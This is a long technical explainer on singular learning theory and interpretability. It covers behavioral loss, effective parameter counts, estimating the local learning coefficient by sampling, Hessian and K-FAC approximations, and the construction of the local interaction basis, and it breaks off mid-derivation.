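The behavioral loss is the squared distance between a network's outputs and the trained network's outputs, summed over the n training inputs. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared distance with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The trained weights always have zero behavioral loss, so they are a minimum even if training stopped early. Any other weights with zero behavioral loss give the same outputs on every training input. Since equal outputs are a stricter requirement than equal training loss, the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the behavioral loss is at least as high as that of the training loss.

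Their remaining objection concerns the limit ε → 0, which counts only exact degeneracy. They think of a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise. In a transformer trained on modular addition, for example, removing certain parts improves the loss, so those parts are probably leftovers from incomplete training. Two such networks may run the same algorithm and differ only in the leftovers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep ε finite and define the effective parameter count as

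N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

where λ_B(ε) is the slope for the behavioral loss. They conjecture that the invariant description they are looking for would need this many parameters to capture the network's behavior up to noise of size ε. In the next section, the count separates into contributions from unused activation directions and other structures inside a network.

They leave the choice of ε open and suggest setting it to suit the question. For several networks trained on the same task from different random starts, for example, ε could be about as large as the variance between them. The choice can matter a great deal. In the fourth landscape, the single weight counts as 0.99 of a parameter at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 0.52 at ε = 10⁻².

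At finite ε, N_eff also depends on the choice of neighborhood and coordinates. Suppose a direction adds hw² to the loss and w can range from −1 to 1. The direction counts as one parameter when ε is below h and as none when ε is above h, because the whole range then fits within the limit. If w can range from −10 to 10, the switch happens at 100h. The LLC is independent of coordinates only in the limit ε → 0. For L = w² with unlimited range, the slope is 1/2 at every ε. If we write w = u + u³ and measure volume in u, the slope is still about 1/2 for small ε but falls toward 1/6 for large ε.

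### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space of millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander near their trained values w* and measuring how much the loss rises. Their method samples from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),  β = 1/log n

where L is the loss on the n training examples. The first term favors weights with low loss. The second pulls them back toward w*, with a strength γ that the researcher chooses. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats one step many times. It computes the loss gradient on a small batch of data, moves the weights downhill and toward w*, and adds random noise. After discarding the early steps, one averages the loss over the rest:

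LLC estimate = nβ · (average loss during sampling − loss at w*)

The formula works because the volume determines how often each loss value occurs. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this amount by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. The calculation doesn't use second derivatives, so it also works at points like the center of the cross.

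The estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the number of data points n, because the sampled losses exceed the minimum by about λ·(log n)/n. For c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, a perfect sampler with no pull toward w* would give 0.27 at n = 1,000 and 0.44 at n = 1,000,000, although the true LLC is 0.5. Researchers who report an estimate have therefore in effect chosen an ε, even if they did not intend to.

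If w* is not a minimum, the sampler can find weights with lower loss, and the estimate can be negative. This can't happen with the behavioral loss, which is never below zero. The estimate also depends on the step size, the pull γ and the number of steps. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning to stay numerically stable. Researchers can check these settings on networks with known coefficients. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities between layers.

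### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The effective parameter count describes the loss landscape around a given set of weights, regardless of how training reached them. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect trained networks to be more degenerate than their architecture requires, because singular learning theory predicts a preference for degenerate weights. Watanabe's theorems establish that preference for a Bayesian learner in the limit of infinite data, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, follows a single path through weight space on a limited dataset. Levine describes the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as an open problem.

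In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objects that the theory ignores which function each weight setting computes, and that it mostly concerns infinite data, where classical statistics already explains good generalization. A low λ means that many nearby weights fit equally well, but the theorems don't guarantee that the function they compute is simple. Skalse does not think SGD is the main difficulty, since in his view experiments show that it behaves much like Bayesian sampling.

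Skalse's example in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is a model with 15 weights that outputs a polynomial. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, the coefficient of x² is a product of three, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ among the natural polynomials through a single data point, so the model would be biased toward it over simpler ones. The example does not quite work, because with enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, as the product in w₁²w₂² does, and every polynomial has λ = 5/2. But a one-weight model, (1 + a³)x⁴, supports his point. It computes x⁴ at a = 0, where λ is 1/6, and the zero function at a = −1, where λ is 1/2, so the theory does favor the more complicated function.

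Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on the LLC with Lau, replied that λ measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, not how simple a function is. One function can therefore have different effective parameter counts in different architectures. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. It does reduce that question to why their loss, their λ and a related quantity called the singular fluctuation are low. Skalse agreed that this was his criticism. He added that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that this is an extra assumption.

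The infinite-data limit matters more for the counting. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory's errors at finite data could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In the cross example, convergence is slow even with two weights. As ε falls, more of the low-loss area lies near the crossing point, the most degenerate part. The central square in which both weights are below 0.1 in size holds 18% of the low-loss area at ε = 10⁻⁴ and still only 69% at 10⁻¹², a scale that the posterior reaches after roughly a trillion data points. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) argues that exact singularities matter mainly because of this limit, and that with finite data a sizable volume of good weights exists without them. This is a reason to use a finite ε, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, but Watanabe's theorems then no longer guarantee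 what the count predicts.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) replaces the Bayesian learner with a model of training. It treats SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions are the pores. If the process reaches a steady state, its distribution is a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more weight to regions SGD can reach easily. The derivation assumes large batches.

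Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with added random noise in the limit of a small learning rate. On w₁²w₂², the weights stay close to the cross and move along one of its arms. Noise in the other weight pulls them toward the center, and this pull grows without bound as they approach it, so a path should reach the crossing and stay there. Larsson's analysis suggests that, in general, paths move from regions of higher λ to regions of lower λ. Skalse has a counterexample in which a random walk spends little time near the most degenerate point, but its loss is not analytic, and Larsson's results require an analytic loss. Networks with GELU or tanh neurons meet that condition, while ReLU networks do not. Larsson also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary SGD, and has not proved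 that the actual paths converge to the predicted ones.

Even if gradient descent favors low λ, the theory does not predict how long it takes to get there. Cullen and colleagues examine this in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to generalize. The dataset stays fixed throughout, so a growing n cannot explain the change. They use λ to predict which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and treat when SGD leaves the memorizing solution as a separate question about optimization.

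## Theory: degeneracy that depends on the data

The effective parameter count measures how degenerate a network is, but it does not show which parts of the network cause the degeneracy. To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues examine the Hessian of the behavioral loss. At the trained weights, this Hessian depends only on first derivatives, which factor into activations and Jacobians.

### The Hessian as a table of products

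An output's weight gradient is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. If the weights change a little, the output shifts, to first order, by the sum of each weight's change times its derivative. The behavioral loss is the average squared shift, so its Hessian consists of averaged products of two derivatives:

H_ab = (2/n) Σₓ Σ_k (∂f_k/∂θ_a) · (∂f_k/∂θ_b)

Here θ_a and θ_b are two weights, k runs over the outputs and x over the n inputs. Most Hessians have another term, which contains the network's second derivatives. That term vanishes here because its coefficient is the gap between the outputs of the changed and the trained network, which is zero at the trained weights. With the KL divergence in place of the squared distance, some outputs count more than others, but the argument is otherwise much the same.

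A table of averaged products like this is called a Gram matrix. For y = a·b·x, the derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax, and the Gram matrix has the eigenvalues 0 and 2m(a² + b²) found earlier.

An eigenvalue is zero when the derivatives are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, is zero for every output on every data point. Every free direction gives a zero eigenvalue, but a direction along which the loss is quartic does too, so the number of nonzero eigenvalues is only a lower bound on the effective parameter count in the limit ε → 0. With n data points and K outputs, at most nK eigenvalues can be nonzero, so a network with more than nK weights has zero eigenvalues whatever it computes.

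Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) prove in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that, for fixed inputs and almost all weights, the number of nonzero eigenvalues depends only on which neurons each input turns on. In their experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this number fell during training. When they allowed any inputs instead of only the data, it stayed close to the number of parameters. Most of the freedom in these networks therefore came from the data rather than the architecture.

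The weight gradient itself is a product. A weight W_ij multiplies activation h_j of one layer and adds the result to the weighted sum p_i of neuron i in the next. By the chain rule,

∂f_k/∂W_ij = (∂f_k/∂p_i) · h_j

The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian from the next layer's sums to the outputs, and the second is an activation. Biases fit the same pattern if we treat them as weights on an extra activation that always equals 1. Bushnaq and colleagues derive one kind of degeneracy from each factor, and find a third in neurons that switch on and off together.

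### Linearly dependent activations

Suppose that h₃ = h₁ + 2h₂ on every data point. If we raise a neuron's weight on h₃ by t, lower its weight on h₁ by t and lower its weight on h₂ by 2t, its weighted sum stays the same. We can choose t separately for each neuron in the next layer, so one dependency gives as many free directions as that layer has neurons. We can move any distance along these directions, in any combination, without changing the layer's sums. Five dependencies before a layer of 60 neurons give 300 free directions, which lowers the effective parameter count by 300.

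Linear dependencies among the activations correspond to zero eigenvalues of the activation Gram matrix, whose entries are the products h_j·h_j′ averaged over the data. A neuron with constant output on the data also creates a dependency, because its output is a multiple of the extra activation that always equals 1, so a bias can replace it. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports a search for such cases in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using weights sampled from a Bayesian posterior. The search checked whether a weighted combination of neurons with similar activations stayed constant over the training data. These redundancies became more common in larger models and appeared in nearly every sample.

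A weaker condition is enough to free a direction in the weights of a single neuron. The neuron's Jacobian entry is zero whenever it is off, so the dependency needs to hold only on the data points where it is on. This frees one direction instead of one for each neuron in the layer, and it works only for changes too small to switch the neuron on at the other data points. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) prove a version of this for all inputs, under some geometric conditions, in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*.

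In real networks no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so we need a threshold. Let s be the root-mean-square size of the activations along one principal direction, and suppose that the Jacobians are about 1. Changing a weight on that direction by δ shifts the next layer's sum by about δs and raises the loss by about δ²s². If we allow the loss to rise by ε, the weight can move by about √ε/s. For ε = 10⁻⁴, that is 0.1 if s = 0.1, but 10 if s = 0.001, which is far larger than a typical weight.

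Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused when s is below √ε, and subtract one parameter for each neuron in the next layer. This is the same threshold as for the loss hw² in the previous section, with h = s², and it moves in the same way if the weights can range more widely. It also moves if later layers amplify the direction. Similarly, for transformers that model sequences, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) splits patterns in the data into modes of different strength and shows theoretically that estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) are insensitive to modes below a threshold.

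### Linearly dependent Jacobians

The other factor can be degenerate too. Suppose that shifting the next layer's sums along some direction r has no first-order effect on the outputs for any data point. Then we can change the weights from any activation in the earlier layer by a small amount along r, also with no first-order effect on the outputs. Each such direction gives as many zero eigenvalues as the earlier layer has activations. For example, between a layer of 100 neurons and a layer of 60, one dependency among the Jacobians gives 100 zero eigenvalues, while one among the activations gives 60.

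Changing the weights along these zero-eigenvalue directions can still change the loss. When activations are linearly dependent, some weight changes leave the next layer's sums unchanged. Here the sums do change, and the Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes. For example, take an output p² with p = w·h and a trained weight of w = 0. The Jacobian 2p is zero on all the data, and so is the Hessian. But changing w to δ changes the output by δ²h², so the loss grows like δ⁴, as in the quartic landscape, and the weight counts as half a parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues count zero eigenvalues here but warn that higher-order terms can still constrain the weights.

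A ReLU neuron that is off on every data point has both kinds of degeneracy. Small changes to its incoming weights leave it off, and its outgoing weights have no effect because its activation is always zero. Grigsby and colleagues note that when all layers have the same width, each such neuron removes twice that width from the number of independent directions.

### Synchronized neurons

Two ReLU neurons are synchronized if they are on for exactly the same data points. They act as a linear layer when on and output zero when off, so we can mix them much as we can mix the hidden activations of a linear network.

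Suppose that two synchronized neurons have the sums (2, 1) on one data point and (−1, −3) on another, and that their outgoing weights are 1 and 4. They contribute 2 + 4 = 6 on the first point and 0 on the second. Adding the second neuron's incoming weights to the first's changes the sums to (3, 1) and (−4, −3). If the outgoing weights also change to 1 and 3, the contributions are still 6 and 0. On an input that switches on only one of the two neurons, the same change alters their contribution. For the sums (1, −2), the original pair contributes 1, but after the change the sums are (−1, −2) and the pair contributes 0.

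For a block S of synchronized neurons, the general change replaces their incoming weights W_in with C·W_in and their outgoing weights W_out with W_out·C⁻¹, where the matrix C must not alter the on-off pattern. Any C with nonnegative entries works, as does any C close enough to the identity, provided that no input sum is exactly zero. Since C has |S|² entries, the block has up to |S|² free directions. Three synchronized neurons have nine, of which three are the ordinary rescalings that every ReLU neuron allows and six exist only because of the synchronization.

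If all the neurons in a layer are synchronized, the weight matrices before and after it act as one matrix. When the layers have equal width, there are then as many free directions as weights in one of the two matrices. A linear step therefore adds nothing to the effective parameter count. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret this to mean that the step passes variables on without computing anything new.

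The count of |S|² requires the neurons' sums to be linearly independent over the data. If the sums span only s dimensions, the count for dependent activations already includes some of the freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues put the remaining freedom at s², but this is too low. Two neurons with identical sums have s = 1, yet each can be rescaled separately, which gives two free directions. When the outgoing weights are independent, the correct number is |S|·s.

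A network can have synchronized neurons without having surplus neurons. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct deep ReLU networks in which two neurons of the last hidden layer are always on. This pair has four free directions, two of which are ordinary rescalings. For a set of weights with positive volume, these directions remain free even though no network with fewer neurons in the same layers computes the same function.

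Neurons in a trained network are unlikely to synchronize exactly, so a loss limit is necessary here as well. If two neurons disagree on one data point in a thousand, and their outputs there are about 0.1, treating them as synchronized causes a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵. This is below a limit of ε = 10⁻⁴, so they count as synchronized, assuming again that later layers do not amplify the error.

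In attention layers, the attention pattern takes the place of the on-off pattern. If two heads have the same attention pattern on all the training data, we can mix their values as if they were one head of twice the width. For two heads of width 64, this raises the number of free directions in the value and output weights from 2 × 64² = 8,192 to 128² = 16,384. The heads that Ông and Bökman found with identical query-key products are a special case whose patterns match on every input.

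### Freedom that the three sources miss

Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect dependent activations, dependent Jacobians and synchronized neurons to account for all the degeneracy in real networks. Each entry of the gradient is the product of an activation and a Jacobian entry, so it is zero on all the data if, at every data point, either the activation or the Jacobian entry is zero. This can happen even when the activations are linearly independent and the Jacobians are too.

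Grigsby and colleagues describe how this happens in a ReLU network. If two neurons in neighboring layers are never on together, the weight between them can change without affecting the output, because either the earlier neuron sends zero or the later one outputs zero. Their partial list of mechanisms also includes a later ReLU that outputs zero over a region of inputs and so hides detail that earlier layers built there.

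Their experiments on how width and depth affect hidden symmetries suggest that such cases are common in small networks. They drew 5,000 random weight settings for each architecture and estimated the number of independent directions from the gradients at many random inputs. With four layers of weights, 25% of networks of width 5 had no freedom beyond rescaling, as did 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. In some architectures, the counts clustered at values one layer width apart, which neither a dead neuron nor a pair of neurons that are never on together would explain. A single dependency among activations or Jacobians would free about that many directions, but Grigsby and colleagues do not determine the cause.

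*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), which counts the input and output as layers, describes every weight setting that computes the same function as a given generic ReLU network with one hidden layer and no removable neurons. Apart from rescaling and reordering neurons, the weights can differ in two ways. The neurons that are always active can share their combined linear map differently, and the other neurons can switch which side of their boundary they are active on. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), such a switch changes the output only by a linear term, which the always-active neurons can sometimes cancel.

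### One missing interaction for each free direction

If weights are free to vary, we can set some of them to zero, and a zero weight means that two variables do not interact. Bushnaq and colleagues use this in a construction for fully connected ReLU networks, which starts at the input and treats each layer as follows.

1. Remove dependent activations. Keep a set of linearly independent activations and write the others in terms of them. If h₃ = h₁ + 2h₂, a neuron with the weights (1, 0, 4) computes the same sum with the weights (5, 8, 0). Doing this for every neuron in the next layer disconnects h₃ completely, so each dependency produces one zero weight for each neuron in the next layer. Five dependencies before a layer of 60 neurons produce 300 zeros, the same number as the free directions.

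2. Group the next layer's neurons into synchronized blocks. In each block, choose as many of the kept activations as the block has neurons, so that the weights from these activations to the block form an invertible square matrix.

3. Multiply the block's activations by the inverse of that matrix. If two synchronized neurons have the incoming weights (1, 2, 5) and (3, 4, 6), the square is made up of the first two columns, and the new incoming weights are (1, 0, −4) and (0, 1, 4.5). A block of |S| neurons gains |S|² − |S| zeros, one for each free direction other than the ordinary rescalings. The zeros from the first step remain, because multiplying a column of zeros leaves it zero.

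4. Apply the opposite change to the block's outgoing weights, so that the output stays the same on the data. Then treat the new coordinates as the activations of this layer and repeat the steps for the next one.

The third step relies on the neurons in a block all being on or off together, so it doesn't matter whether the mixing happens before or after the switch. Bushnaq and colleagues write this as an equation in which the mixing matrix passes through the ReLU. That equation holds only if the mixing preserves signs, and an inverse often has negative entries. So the new coordinates are combinations of neurons that share a switch, but they are not always ReLU neurons themselves.

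At the end of the construction, each free direction from dependent activations or synchronized neurons, apart from the ordinary rescalings, corresponds to at least one pair of variables that do not interact. The construction does not use dependent Jacobians. Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis for practical use. It removes dependent activations and Jacobians but does not deal with synchronized neurons.

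The result guarantees a number of zeros but not their positions. In the first step, we could have kept h₁ and h₃ instead of h₁ and h₂. The neuron's weights would then stay at (1, 0, 4), and it would interact with h₃ instead of h₂. All equivalent weight settings give the same graph only once we fix a rule for which activations to keep. The result also does not make a network sparse if the network has little degeneracy. Between layers of 100 and 60 neurons, 300 zeros are 5% of the 6,000 weights. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the construction as a first example rather than a practical method, because it is awkward to extend to dependencies that hold only approximately.

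### Why modular networks might be more degenerate

So far we have counted free directions separately, but they can interfere with each other. The loss L = w₁²w₂² is zero on a cross, and at the center of the cross each weight is free only while the other stays at zero. The effective parameter count there is 1, so the two weights together provide 2 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the effective count at the center is ½, so they provide 1.5. If the loss did not depend on either weight, they would provide 2.

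*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) proves the earlier rule that learning coefficients add when losses with no weights in common are summed. It also proves that the coefficient of a product of two such losses is the smaller of their coefficients.

Bushnaq and colleagues apply this to a network made of two modules, each with its own inputs, outputs and weights. If no connections link the modules, the behavioral loss is the sum of the modules' separate losses. Moving along a free direction in one module cannot affect the other, so the degrees of freedom add up. In a connected network, a change in one part can alter the other part's input, and the free directions may interfere as they do in the cross. So all else equal, modular networks should have a lower LLC. If training favors a low LLC, it should also favor modular networks.

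They list several ways the argument could fail. The sum holds only while the weights between the modules stay fixed at zero, and the argument does not limit how many effective parameters those weights add once they can vary. There may be so many more solutions without modules that the most degenerate solution is among them. Modularity could also raise the number of effective parameters for some other reason, or a task may have no modular solution with a low loss. Still, they know of no compelling reason to expect networks without modules to have an advantage. They cite earlier experiments in which trained vision networks had more modular weights than comparable random networks, which fits the argument but does not show that degeneracy is the cause.

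### Adding up the connections between modules

Real modules would exchange some information. Suppose the second module reads a few activations v₁, …, v_m of the first. A free direction in the first module cannot interfere with the second if it leaves all of these activations unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the first module's loss, equal to the mean squared change in each v_i. With the weights between the modules fixed, they take the effective parameter count to be twice the sum of the second module's coefficient and the coefficient of this constrained loss. Strictly, this is an upper limit when the second module responds smoothly to its inputs, because some changes in the v_i may not affect it.

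Weak connections should matter less than strong ones. If the second module reads v_i through a weight w_i, an error in v_i affects the loss in proportion to w_i². A loss limit of ε then allows a mean squared error of about ε/w_i² in v_i. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the allowed error is 10⁻⁴ for a weight of 1 and 10⁻² for a weight of 0.1. For a weight of 0.01 it is 1, which hardly constrains an activation of ordinary size. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that every connection of weight 1 would remove the same number γ of degrees of freedom. A connection with a weight between √ε and 1 then removes

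γ · (1 − 2 · log w_i / log ε)

and a weaker one removes none. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.1 removes half as much as a weight of 1, so two connections of 0.1 cost as much as one of 1.

To add up connections, we therefore divide each weight by √ε and sum the logarithms. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest searching for modules by dividing the interaction graph so that this sum, taken over the connections between the parts, is as small as possible. This can give different results from adding the weights themselves. At ε = 10⁻⁴, ten connections of 0.02 have a sum of about 3.0 in base-10 logarithms, compared with 2 for a single connection of 1. Minimizing the sum of logarithms therefore favors cutting the one strong connection, while adding the weights would favor cutting the ten weak ones, which total only 0.2.

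The rule also differs from their definition of the effective parameter count, because it measures the total volume of weight space that a connection removes, while the definition uses the slope of log V. Changing w_i moves the log V curve up or down without changing its slope, so under the definition any connection well above √ε would count for the full γ. Bushnaq and colleagues present the logarithmic rule as a rough first guess, partly because the constraints from different connections are rarely independent.

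## How the local interaction basis is built

Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis in place of the exact construction. It starts from an approximation to the Hessian of the behavioral loss. Their companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*, turns it into a working algorithm, LIB, which uses derivatives of the next layer rather than of the outputs.

### Splitting the Hessian into two small matrices

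Each entry of the Hessian is an average over the data of two activations times two Jacobian entries. Suppose that we average the activations and the Jacobians separately and multiply the results. For two weights W_ij and W_i′j′ in the same layer, this gives

Hessian entry ≈ 2 · G_jj′ · K_ii′

Here G is the activation Gram matrix, and K is the Gram matrix of the Jacobians from the next layer's weighted sums to the outputs. This approximation is called Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). Martens and Grosse (2015) developed it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. They applied it to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast a model's predicted distribution changes as the weights move. If the behavioral loss is a KL divergence, its Hessian at the trained weights equals the Fisher matrix.

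A layer with 100 inputs and 60 neurons has 6,000 weights, so its part of the Hessian has 36 million entries, while G and K together have only 13,600. The Kronecker product of G and K is the matrix that contains every entry of G times every entry of K. According to *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), the exact matrix for a layer is a sum of many Kronecker products, one for each combination of data point and output, and K-FAC replaces the sum with a single product.

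The eigenvectors factor in the same way. If an eigenvector of G has eigenvalue a and an eigenvector of K has eigenvalue b, then a weight change that maps the first eigenvector to the second has curvature 2ab, which is zero if either eigenvalue is zero. We can therefore solve two small eigenvalue problems instead of one very large one.

### The two independence assumptions

K-FAC assumes that a layer's activations and Jacobians vary independently. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic conditions. The assumption fails, for example, if an activation is 1 on half of the data and 0 on the rest, and the Jacobian entry it multiplies is 1 where the activation is 0 and 0 elsewhere. The weight between them has no first-order effect, so its Hessian entry is 0, but the factorized formula gives 2 · ½ · ½ = ½. The approximation therefore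 fails to detect that a weight is free to vary when the two neurons it connects are never on together.

Martens and Grosse checked the assumption on a small tanh network partly trained to classify digits. The total error over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers was 2,894. They also derived an upper bound of 4,135 from statistics that are zero when the variables are jointly Gaussian. The similar size of the two numbers suggests that the non-Gaussian part of the data causes the error, but neither number measures the error relative to the Fisher matrix itself.

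Later measurements show that the error can be substantial. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) compares the Fisher matrices of a network's last layer using a correction factor that equals 1 under independence. On a vision transformer, this factor ranged from 0.35 to 1.11. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared K-FAC with EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but corrects its eigenvalues. The uncorrected eigenvalues accounted for 60% of the gap between K-FAC and the true Hessian after 10 epochs of training, and 41% after 1,000. Wrong eigenvalues do less harm than wrong eigenvectors when finding a basis, because they change the ranking of the directions but not the directions themselves. However, K-FAC's eigenvectors also became less accurate as the networks got deeper.

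The derivation of the interaction basis also assumes that layers are independent, so that Hessian entries for pairs of weights in different layers are zero. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists this assumption among the errors that its method corrects. In y = a·b·x with a = 2 and b = 3, the Hessian is 2m times the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), where m is the average of x², and its eigenvalues are 0 and 26m. Replacing both 6s with zeros changes the eigenvalues to 18m and 8m, which removes the free direction because that direction changes both layers at once.

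Bushnaq and colleagues cite Martens and Grosse as having tested both assumptions, but Martens and Grosse's results only partly support the assumption that layers are independent. In their example network, the inverse of the Fisher matrix was close to block-diagonal, meaning that most of its large entries linked weights in the same layer, but the Fisher matrix itself was not. Since small eigenvalues of a matrix become large ones in its inverse, this result fits the idea that nearly flat directions lie within single layers. It gives less reason to expect the same of steep directions.

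### From the Hessian to a basis

The eigenvectors of K are directions in the next layer's sums, but a basis for the activations h needs directions in the current layer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply the chain rule through the weights W, which replaces K with M = WᵀKW. M is the Gram matrix of the derivatives of the outputs with respect to h. If a direction in h has no first-order effect on the outputs, whether because of W or later layers, it is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue zero.

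The next step is to find a basis in which G and M are both diagonal. A rotation can diagonalize one symmetric matrix, but usually not two. We therefore first rotate to the principal axes of the activations and divide each coordinate by its typical size. This step, known as whitening, turns G into the identity matrix. Any further rotation leaves the identity unchanged, so we can choose one that diagonalizes M.

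LIB works through the chosen layers from the output back to the input. In every layer except the last, it takes these steps:

1. Subtract from each activation its mean over the dataset. A matrix H, unrelated to the Hessian, does this.
2. Compute the Gram matrix G of the centered activations and split it into G = UᵀDU. The rows of U are the principal directions, and D holds the variance along each. Rotate the activations with U, as in PCA.
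3. Drop the directions whose variance is almost zero, and divide each of the others by its standard deviation. The matrix (D^½)⁺ does both, because its entries are 1/√d for nonzero variances d and 0 for the rest.
4. For every data point, compute the Jacobian J from these whitened activations to the next layer's LIB features. Average JᵀJ over the data to get M.
5. Split M into VᵀΛV and rotate with V.
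6. Drop the directions whose eigenvalue in Λ is almost zero, and multiply each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue.

In matrix form, the new activations are ĥ = C·h, where

C = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U H

The last layer has no layer after it, so Bushnaq and colleagues only center its activations and rotate them to the PCA basis. They don't whiten them, which would make every direction of the output count equally.

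The main text of the theory paper divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues of M instead of multiplying by them, which would make the most influential features the smallest. The paper's own derivation for linear networks multiplies by them, and so does the LIB paper.

After whitening, one unit of activation is one standard deviation, so an eigenvalue λ in Λ measures how much a typical variation in that direction affects the next layer. Multiplying the feature by √λ gives it a standard deviation of √λ, so features with larger standard deviations affect the next layer more.

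By default, the code removes only directions with eigenvalues below 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to a typical activation size of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. In the theory, a direction counts as unused at a loss limit of ε = 10⁻⁴ if its typical size is below 0.01. LIB therefore keeps many directions that are unused by the theory's standard, and their small scale indicates that they matter little.

### Two small cases

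Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with mean zero, h₁ with variance 100 and h₂ with variance 1, and the next layer computes p = h₂. PCA ranks h₁ first because it accounts for 99% of the variance. LIB whitens the activations by dividing h₁ by 10 and leaving h₂ unchanged. The Jacobian from the whitened activations to p is (0, 1), so M has an eigenvalue of 0 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. LIB therefore drops h₁ and keeps h₂.

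If a second neuron in the next layer computes 0.01·h₁, the typical variation of 10 in h₁ changes that neuron by 0.1. The singular value for h₁ is therefore 0.1, compared with 1 for h₂. LIB now keeps both directions but ranks h₂ first.

For the other case, suppose the activations are already white and the next layer computes

p₁ = 2h₁ + h₂,  p₂ = h₁ + 2h₂

Each activation affects each sum, so there are four interactions. PCA cannot improve on this, because the activations vary equally in every direction and it has no reason to prefer one set of axes. The matrix M = WᵀW has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and its eigenvectors point along h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. In the next layer, the principal directions are p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂, and

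p₁ + p₂ = 3(h₁ + h₂),  p₁ − p₂ = h₁ − h₂

Only two interactions remain, with singular values 3 and 1. LIB multiplies the first feature by 3, so both interactions have a weight of 1 in LIB coordinates, and the strengths 3 and 1 appear as the sizes of the features.

### Linear networks

The same simplification happens in every network without nonlinearities. Write h̃ for the whitened activations in the next-to-last layer, and W̃ for the weight matrix rewritten to act on them, so that the output is y = W̃h̃. Let W̃ = AΣBᵀ be its singular value decomposition. Then:

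- The Gram matrix of y is W̃W̃ᵀ = AΣ²Aᵀ, so the last layer's basis gives the coordinates Aᵀy.
- The matrix M is W̃ᵀW̃ = BΣ²Bᵀ, so the coordinates of the layer before are ΣBᵀh̃.
- Since Aᵀy = AᵀAΣBᵀh̃ = ΣBᵀh̃, the two sets of coordinates are equal.

Each feature thus feeds exactly one feature in the next layer, with weight 1. The same argument applies to earlier layers, with the LIB features in place of y. At each step, constructing the basis amounts to an SVD of the weight matrix as it acts on whitened activations, which can differ from the SVD of the original weights. Every layer ends up with the same features, the principal components of the network's output.

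Suppose x has mean zero and variance 1 in the network y = a·b·x. For a = 2 and b = 3, the hidden activation is 2x. Whitening turns it into x, and the derivative of y with respect to the whitened activation is 6, so the LIB feature is 6x. For a = 6 and b = 1, the hidden activation is 6x, which also whitens to x, so the LIB feature is again 6x. LIB therefore gives the same description of both networks, with the product ab = 6 as the size of the feature.

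### Invariance

Bushnaq and colleagues prove that this works for any invertible linear change of a layer's activations. Replacing h with Rh and W with WR⁻¹, where R is invertible, leaves the values passed to the rest of the network unchanged. For simplicity, take the activations to be centered and G to have full rank, and let P = D^(−½)U be the whitening matrix.

After the change, the Gram matrix is RGRᵀ, and whitening uses another matrix, P_R. Both matrices must turn their Gram matrices into the identity:

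PGPᵀ = I,  P_R(RGRᵀ)P_Rᵀ = I

The matrix Q = P_R·R·P⁻¹ converts the old whitened activations into the new ones. Because PGPᵀ = I, we have G = P⁻¹(P⁻¹)ᵀ, and therefore

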